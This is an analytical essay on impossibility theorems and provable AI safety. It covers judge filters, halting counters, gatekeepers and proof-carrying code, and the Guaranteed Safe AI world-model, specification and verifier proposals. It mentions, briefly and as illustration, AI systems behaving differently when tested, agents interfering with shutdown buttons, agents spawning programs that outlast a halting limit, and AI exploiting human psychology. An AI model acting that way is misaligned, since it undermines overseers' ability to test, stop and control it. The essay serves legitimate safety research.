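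The hard part was making the codes efficient. As Costello and Forney explain in *Channel Coding* (2006), a long code chosen at random is very likely to be good, but the obvious way to decode it is to compare the received block with the block for every possible message. For messages of 100 bits, that takes about 10³⁰ comparisons.

*On the Computability of Finding Capacity-Achieving Codes* (Gkekas, Mitsiou and colleagues, 2025) proves that an algorithm can, in principle, find a good code by brute force for any channel with computable probabilities and any rational rate below capacity. The algorithm goes through all the codes of each length, calculating the error rate of each, until it finds a code whose error rate is low enough. But there are already 2⁶²⁴ candidates, or about 7 × 10¹⁸⁷, for sending one of 16 messages in a block of seven bits. Shannon's colleague Richard Hamming used mathematical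 structure to devise a code of this size that corrects any single error, without trying them all.

An earlier theorem shows that no algorithm can construct good codes for every channel in certain families. Gkekas and colleagues explain that this does not contradict their theorem, because the two concern different tasks. The earlier theorem requires the algorithm to produce a code of any length the user requests, with performance that approaches the ideal as the length grows, whereas their own algorithm chooses the length itself.

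Aligned superintelligence differs from error-correcting codes in several ways that weaken the comparison. The most important is that good codes are common. If the average error rate across all codes is one in a million, at most one code in a thousand can have an error rate above one in a thousand, so almost any code will do. Nobody has proved anything like this about aligned superintelligences. Roko's first proof relies on choosing the best member of a finite set, and would still hold if all the others were terrible.

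Engineers also had a clear goal for error-correcting codes, a low error rate, which they could calculate or measure by sending messages. There is no agreed measure of whether an AI system acts as people want. Engineers could replace a code that garbled messages, but people may not be able to replace a superintelligence that behaves badly. An AI system might also behave differently when it is being tested, which random noise does not do.

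### Which theorems could conflict with an existence proof

Brcic and Yampolskiy sort impossibility theorems by the mechanism behind them. This helps in discovering new theorems, but not in judging whether one contradicts a proof that a safe system exists. For example, their class of deductive limits includes both the uncontainability and the uncontrollability of AI. Uncontainability rests on a theorem that no universal test exists, which is compatible with a proof that a controllable superintelligence exists. Only uncontrollability, the claim that nobody could control a superintelligence at all, could contradict such a proof.

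Even a theorem that rules out a whole class of systems contradicts an existence proof only if both use the same definitions. Thornley's First Theorem shows that agents of a certain kind will interfere with their shutdown button, and Nayebi describes an agent that won't. These results don't conflict because Nayebi's agent has a preference about whether it manipulates the button, and one of Thornley's premises excludes such preferences.

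For the theorem of Panigrahy and Sharan, it matters whether the existence proof is constructive. If someone proved that a particular system was accurate, people who accepted the proof would trust the system, so by the theorem it could not be a human-level reasoner. But a nonconstructive proof that some accurate, human-level reasoner exists would be consistent with the theorem, because it wouldn't give anyone a reason to trust a particular system.

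Theorems about values, such as Arrow's, show that no rule with certain properties exists. Roko's first proof assumes a ranking is already given, so it doesn't conflict with them. If someone defined an aligned AI as one that follows a rule meeting all of Arrow's conditions, Arrow's theorem would imply that no such AI exists, and that result would belong in the last row of the table below. Yampolskiy's claim that nobody can control a superintelligence, and Ellen and Landry's claim that no self-sufficient AI stays safe, would also belong there if anyone proved them.

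| What the theorems deny | Main examples | What can still exist | Possible conflict with an existence proof? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A universal test | The containment theorem; the undecidability of alignment; the theorem that no rulebook certifies exactly the safe programs; the theorem on gates for self-improvement | An aligned system and a proof that it is aligned | No |
| A fast test | The budget theorem; the coNP-completeness of checking policies; the NP-completeness of checking ReLU networks | An aligned system that is quick to check | No |
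| A perfect value rule | Arrow's theorem; Arrhenius's theorem on populations; the theorems on inferring preferences and on unhackable proxies | A system aligned with a ranking that people have chosen | No |
| Any system with all the wanted properties | The theorem on accurate, trusted, human-level reasoning; Thornley's First Theorem; Löb's theorem, for theories that vouch for all their own proofs | A system that lacks at least one of the properties | Yes, if both use the same definitions |

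## Building systems from parts already proved safe

Despite the theorems about universal tests, developers can still choose to build a system whose safety is easy to prove. Melo and colleagues draw this conclusion from their own undecidability theorem. They recommend starting with a few parts that provably satisfy a judge function and combining them only in ways that preserve this property.

### An infinite list of systems

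One of their examples is a model that reports how confident it is that a picture shows a cat. This number should be a probability, but ordinary training doesn't prevent the model from reporting 1.4. Suppose we start with parts whose output always lies between 0 and 1, and allow three ways of combining them: multiplying two outputs, averaging two, and subtracting one from 1. None of these can produce a number outside the range, so every system we build in finitely many steps meets the requirement. There are infinitely many such systems, and we don't have to analyse any of them after building it. We have to leave out addition, because 0.7 + 0.6 is 1.3.

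The guarantee covers only the requirement we proved, so a system on this list might output 0.95 for every picture of a dog. To list only systems that recognise cats correctly, we would need a formal definition of what a cat looks like, and nobody has one.

Many requirements are also harder to preserve when parts are combined. Suppose one program correctly calculates a drug dose in milligrams, and another correctly sets a pump to deliver whatever number of micrograms it receives. Together they deliver a thousandth of the intended dose. A proof about the whole system has to cover what the parts assume about each other, and such proofs can be hard to find. *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026) derives sixteen design rules for AI systems from impossibility theorems in four areas. Guo proves a combined guarantee for one of the six possible pairs of areas, reports an obstruction for another and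 leaves the other four open.

### Halting

When the parts have no safety guarantee, Melo and colleagues use a filter that, like the wrapper around the self-modifying core, replaces any output the judge function rejects with an acceptable default. The filtered model is aligned with the judge function however the underlying model works, as long as that model always halts. If it doesn't, it may never produce an output for the judge function to check.

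A language model produces text piece by piece until it generates a stop signal, which may never happen, so developers cap the length. An agent that calls the model repeatedly could still run forever, even if every call ends. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that eventually forces the whole agent into a final state. They give 2⁸⁰ steps as an example of a tractable limit, but that many would take 38 million years at a billion steps a second, so a useful limit would have to be far lower.

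They also suggest reducing the agent's reward by a penalty that grows with time. If a task gives a reward of at most 100 and the penalty grows by 1 each minute, an agent that works for more than 100 minutes ends up with a negative total. The penalty gives a competent agent a reason to stop, while a counter works regardless of the agent's reasons.

Even a counter that halts the agent may not end its effects, because the agent could first start another program that keeps running. The limit therefore has to apply to everything the agent starts. Melo and colleagues compare a system that doesn't halt to the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to fetch water and can't make it stop. The story also illustrates this problem, since the broom carries on after the apprentice has finished casting the spell.

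Melo and colleagues add that halting doesn't make a system aligned, and that the same filter with the judge's verdicts reversed would produce a provably misaligned system. They also say that guaranteed halting makes alignment decidable, which is true only if the inputs are also limited in length. Pérez-Acle's counterexample is a program that receives a number n and prints 1 if some computation M stops within n steps, and 0 otherwise. The program halts on every input, but it prints 0 on all of them exactly when M never stops, so deciding whether it always prints 0 would require solving the halting problem. The filter avoids this difficulty because it checks one output at a time, without having to predict them all.

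### Harm that no single output reveals

Checking one output at a time has its own weakness, because harm can build up across outputs. An assistant that may transfer up to $1,000 from an account without asking can transfer $900 a hundred times. This is easy to fix by also showing the judge the earlier transfers, and Melo and colleagues allow the judge to consider context.

Making sure that the default remains acceptable is harder. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres a second towards an obstacle 50 metres away, and needs 40 metres to stop. Once a second, a judge checks whether the car's next command would cause a collision within that second and, if so, replaces it with "brake". The judge lets the car drive on for the first second, which leaves 30 metres, and for the next, which leaves 10. It then intervenes, but the car hits the obstacle at about 17 metres a second.

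A better judge approves a command only if the car could still stop afterwards. At 50 metres, driving on for a second would leave 30 metres, less than the 40 the car needs to stop, so it brakes at once and stops with 10 metres to spare. At every step, either the command leaves enough room to brake or the car brakes while it still has enough room, so it never hits a stationary obstacle that it detects in time.

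This judge needs correct information about where the obstacle is and how well the brakes work. If ice reduces the braking force to a fifth of the assumed value, the car needs 200 metres to stop, and the proof no longer applies. A guarantee about consequences therefore depends on both the program and a description of the world.

### What a gatekeeper has to admit

Developers can choose which system to build, but a gatekeeper has to deal with programs that other people wrote. Pérez-Acle's admission theorem shows when a gatekeeper can admit programs safely without classifying every program. Let P be the set of programs that follow the rule, and let O be the subset of P that the gatekeeper must admit. The gatekeeper needs a set A that includes everything in O and nothing outside P.

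The theorem has two cases:

- A gatekeeper that must always reach a decision can do the job exactly when some decidable set A lies between O and P.
- A gatekeeper that may leave some programs waiting forever can do it exactly when some confirmable set A does.

The proof is that the programs a successful gatekeeper admits form such a set, and anyone who has such a set can admit exactly its members. Pérez-Acle notes that the case where O and P are the same restates a result by Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider.

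The theorem is useful because it makes us ask which programs we need. No gatekeeper can admit every safe program and reject every unsafe one, but a gatekeeper that only has to admit programs that load a number and return it can check for those two instructions and reject everything else. A company could do something similar on a larger scale by requiring its staff to write reports in a restricted language that has no dangerous operations.

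Letting the gatekeeper reject some safe programs doesn't always help. Suppose people can submit any safe program as urgent or routine, and the gatekeeper must admit the urgent ones but may reject the routine ones. It may then reject infinitely many safe submissions, but it must still recognise every safe program when somebody marks it urgent.

A machine can list the systems that Melo and colleagues build from parts already proved safe, but it may not be able to tell whether a given system is on the list. Given only a system's code, a gatekeeper might have to go through the list until the system appears, and the search would never end if the system isn't there. If the developers supply a record of how they combined the parts, the gatekeeper can check that record instead.

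### Kernel extensions and proof-carrying code

Gatekeepers of this kind are already in use. Linux allows small programs called eBPF extensions to run inside its kernel, the core of the operating system, where one bad memory access could crash the machine. A verifier examines each extension first and rejects any that it can't prove safe. For example, it rejects a program that reads the 50th byte of a network packet without checking that the packet has at least 50 bytes. The program may be safe if every packet on that network is that long, but its author can add the check and resubmit it. Rejecting safe programs is less of a problem when people can rewrite them. The verifier has to be correct, though, and researchers have taken over Linux machines by exploiting mistakes in it.

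In proof-carrying code, which George Necula developed in the 1990s, a program's author supplies a proof that the program meets the rule. The gatekeeper only has to check the proof, which is mechanical, whereas finding one can take years. Any sound checker still fails to certify infinitely many safe programs, by the argument about the program that searches for its own certificate.

To see how much is lost by using the simplest lists, Pérez-Acle tried one for each of the three rules on the small finite machines described earlier, including more than 5 million with five states.

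| Rule | Machines on the simple list | Compliant machines rejected (3 states) | Compliant machines rejected (5 states) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Those with no forbidden operation | 28.1% | 52.7% |
| Confidentiality | Those that never publish anything | 64.7% | 89.1% |
| Response | Those with no loops | None | None |

The lists for safety and confidentiality do worse on larger machines, which can contain more operations that are never reached or do no harm. Pérez-Acle also ran all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions in a simple language. Better methods, which abstain when they lack proof, issued certificates for 98.2% of these programs under the safety rule and for 42.6% of those with a known status under the confidentiality rule, and made no mistakes. These programs are tiny, so the percentages are a poor guide to real software.

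### Proofs for everything dangerous

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose extending proof-carrying code to all powerful AI and to the equipment it might misuse. Computer chips would run only programs that came with a proof of safety, and DNA synthesisers and drones would also need such a proof before acting. Hardware would also enforce rules on how people could change these requirements.

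AI systems would write most of the programs and proofs, but people would control the requirements and the proof checker. The checker can be very simple. One for the Metamath proof system has only about 300 lines of Python. We therefore don't need to trust the AI that writes a proof. No AI, however intelligent, can write a valid proof of something that doesn't follow from the axioms.

Tegmark and Omohundro doubt that neural networks are orderly enough to verify. They expect networks to discover useful algorithms, which other AI tools would extract and rewrite as ordinary code. Working with small parts makes proofs much easier to find. A blind search for a 40-bit proof has about a trillion candidates, but only about 2 million if the proof splits into two independent 20-bit halves.

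Tegmark and Omohundro argue that mathematical proof is the only path to guaranteed safety. They base this on Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that anything true in every situation that fits a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Computers have finitely many states, so the two conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a malicious AI may find.

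This is correct for a finite machine that the axioms describe completely, since checking every case would be a proof. But that proof could have more steps than there are atoms in the universe, so a machine could be safe even though nobody could ever write down the proof. If the axioms leave out part of the real world, the proof may also be missing because the description is incomplete. Tegmark and Omohundro's more modest claim, that a safe world differs from one in which people have very good reason to believe they are safe, is easier to defend. Proof is a particularly good reason when an opponent is looking for flaws.

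### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, including Tegmark and Omohundro, 2024) describes a broader family of approaches. Each has three components, which the self-driving car illustrates.

| Component | What it provides | Example for a car | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | A prediction of what each action would do | Braking distances and the possible movements of other road users | People and other complex systems are hard to model |
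| Specification | A definition of acceptable outcomes | No collisions, and obeying traffic rules | Words such as "harm" are vague |
| Verifier | A guarantee that the system meets the specification in the model | A proof, or an upper limit on the probability of a collision | Proofs are expensive to find |

Without a world model, we can verify only how outputs relate to inputs, as the judge did before we told it about braking distances.

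Dalrymple and colleagues rank versions of each component by how much safety they would provide. World models range from a trained simulator that nobody can interpret to models that experts have fully checked, or that provably follow from the laws of physics. For verifiers, a standard set of tests is at level 2 and a human-readable proof is at level 10. They think strong guarantees require at least level 8, where we know how much of the system's behaviour the checks have not yet covered.

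The specification is easiest to write for a whole system with a narrow job. For example, we can define a collision even though we can't define what a pedestrian looks like to a camera. It is harder to specify that a chatbot must never give harmful advice, because which advice would cause harm depends on countless facts about the world. Forbidding only advice the chatbot believes to be harmful would require a reliable way to read its beliefs. Simpler substitutes for harm may work well until a capable system optimises against them, as with the proxy rewards discussed earlier.

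### From code to the physical world

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of this approach, identifies two critiques as the most substantive: an essay by Andrew Dickson and a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds. Dickson's main objection, from 2024, is that proofs are about symbols, while the threats are in the physical world. Engineers can prove that a spacecraft's landing software contains no errors of certain kinds, but this doesn't prove that the parachute will open. We also need to know that the physical machine matches the one described in the proof.

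The objection is strongest against the more ambitious examples. Tegmark and Omohundro want molecule-designing AI systems to produce only designs that are provably safe for humans. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says they are asking for something like "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Dalrymple and colleagues agree that we can't determine from physics alone whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells.

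Dickson also reads the proposals as promising a 0% failure rate. Agustin Martinez Suñe replies that a specification can allow a small probability of harm, so the verifier only has to prove that the risk stays below that level. This is true of the proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues, but Tegmark and Omohundro do offer certainty to anyone who wants an AI that "never lies, never escapes and never invents bioweapons".

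Allowing for error also shows how accurate the model must be. Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula: if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system provably safe in the model is safe in reality for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. A car that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 in an hour. If ε is one in a million, the formula guarantees only about a 96.5% chance of a safe hour. Guaranteeing 99.9% requires an ε of about one in 36 million. The car may be much safer than this, because most errors in the model won't cause an accident, but the proof doesn't establish that.

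If we can't predict people, we can allow for everything they might do. Suppose a pedestrian stands two metres from a car's path and can run at 5 metres a second, so she could be in front of the car in 0.4 seconds. With the same brakes as before, a car that must be able to stop within that time can go no faster than 2 metres a second, or about 7 kilometres an hour. The proof is sound, but the car is too slow for most buyers. A useful model has to assume that people won't do some of the things they could do, and the model is wrong whenever they do one of them.

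Persuasion is even harder to model. One commenter on the defence asks how anyone could specify that an AI must not exploit human psychology, or set reliable limits on how people might respond to it. No one has a good answer for an AI that talks freely to the public. Restricting what the AI can say would help, but would also make it less useful.

Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the worry that the world is too complex to model. They say that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every safety strategy relies on some assumptions about the world, which a model at least makes explicit. Both points are good, although an explicit assumption can still be false. They also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated and dangerous plans reliably, accurate models of the world must be possible. This argument is less convincing, because an attacker needs to predict the results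 of only one plan that works, whereas the guarantee has to cover every plan the AI might try.

When a guarantee depends on a model, there is good reason to monitor whether the model still fits while the system runs, although another commenter remarks that monitoring would be pointless if we really had a guarantee. In Dalrymple and colleagues' design for a car, monitors check the model's assumptions during the journey, and a simpler backup system takes over if those assumptions fail. If the car detects ice, for instance, it can slow down before it needs to stop.

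Some critics expect too much of proof. Yampolskiy argues that even if we could build a safe system, we couldn't prove it safe, and he quotes Ben Goertzel's worry that physicists might revise the laws the proof relies on. But current physics is extremely accurate under ordinary conditions, and we trust bridges designed using it. Hardware is a more practical concern. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the hardware's physical properties. In some chips, for example, repeatedly reading one row of memory can change bits in a neighboring row.

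### Cheaper proofs

In 2009, researchers completed a proof that the seL4 operating-system kernel does what its specification requires. The kernel had about 8,700 lines of code, and the proof had about 200,000 lines and took roughly 20 person-years. The effort such proofs required was a large part of the case against provable safety. Tegmark and Omohundro predicted in 2023 that AI would soon reduce that effort. At the time, the best AI prover they cited could prove 82.6% of a collection of existing Metamath theorems.

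Their prediction seems to have been right. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge produced with Claude in November 2026 is, according to Yates, about 17 million lines of Lean. That is 85 times the length of the seL4 proof. At seL4's ratio of about 23 lines of proof per line of code, a proof that long would cover a program of around 740,000 lines. The comparison is rough, because proofs in mathematics differ from proofs about software, and a machine-written proof may be much longer than it needs to be. But proof length is now much less of an obstacle, and nobody has to read all 17 million lines to be confident in the result, because a computer checks every step.

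People still have to read the theorem's statement to check that it means what they think it means. This is easy for the Riemann hypothesis, because the statement is short and mathematicians have agreed on its meaning for more than a century. There is no similarly short and agreed statement of "this AI does not harm people".

Even simple specifications can leave gaps. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest proving that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. This would prevent many attacks, but it wouldn't stop someone who tricks an employee into revealing a valid password. A DNA synthesiser that provably never makes any of a thousand listed viruses might still make a dangerous variant that isn't on the list. If proofs were easier to produce, we could prove such statements sooner, but the gaps would remain.

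Proofs that take little effort to produce will probably help most with ordinary software. Hatfield-Dodds welcomes AI tools that produce verified programs, but doesn't consider them a substitute for work on the safety of AI itself. The leading AI systems in 2026 are still neural networks, which Tegmark and Omohundro thought too messy to verify. Pérez-Acle's November 2026 list of gatekeeping methods already in use included kernel verifiers, proof-carrying code, limits on computation, and having a trusted AI model check code from an untrusted one. Experiments provide evidence that the last method works, but there is no proof that covers every program.

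Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI could also help with the specification by proposing candidates, criticising them and finding cases in which two of them conflict. For the DNA synthesiser, it might find a sequence that one definition of "dangerous" covers and another does not. Biologists would still have to work out what the sequence does, and people would have to decide how much risk to accept.
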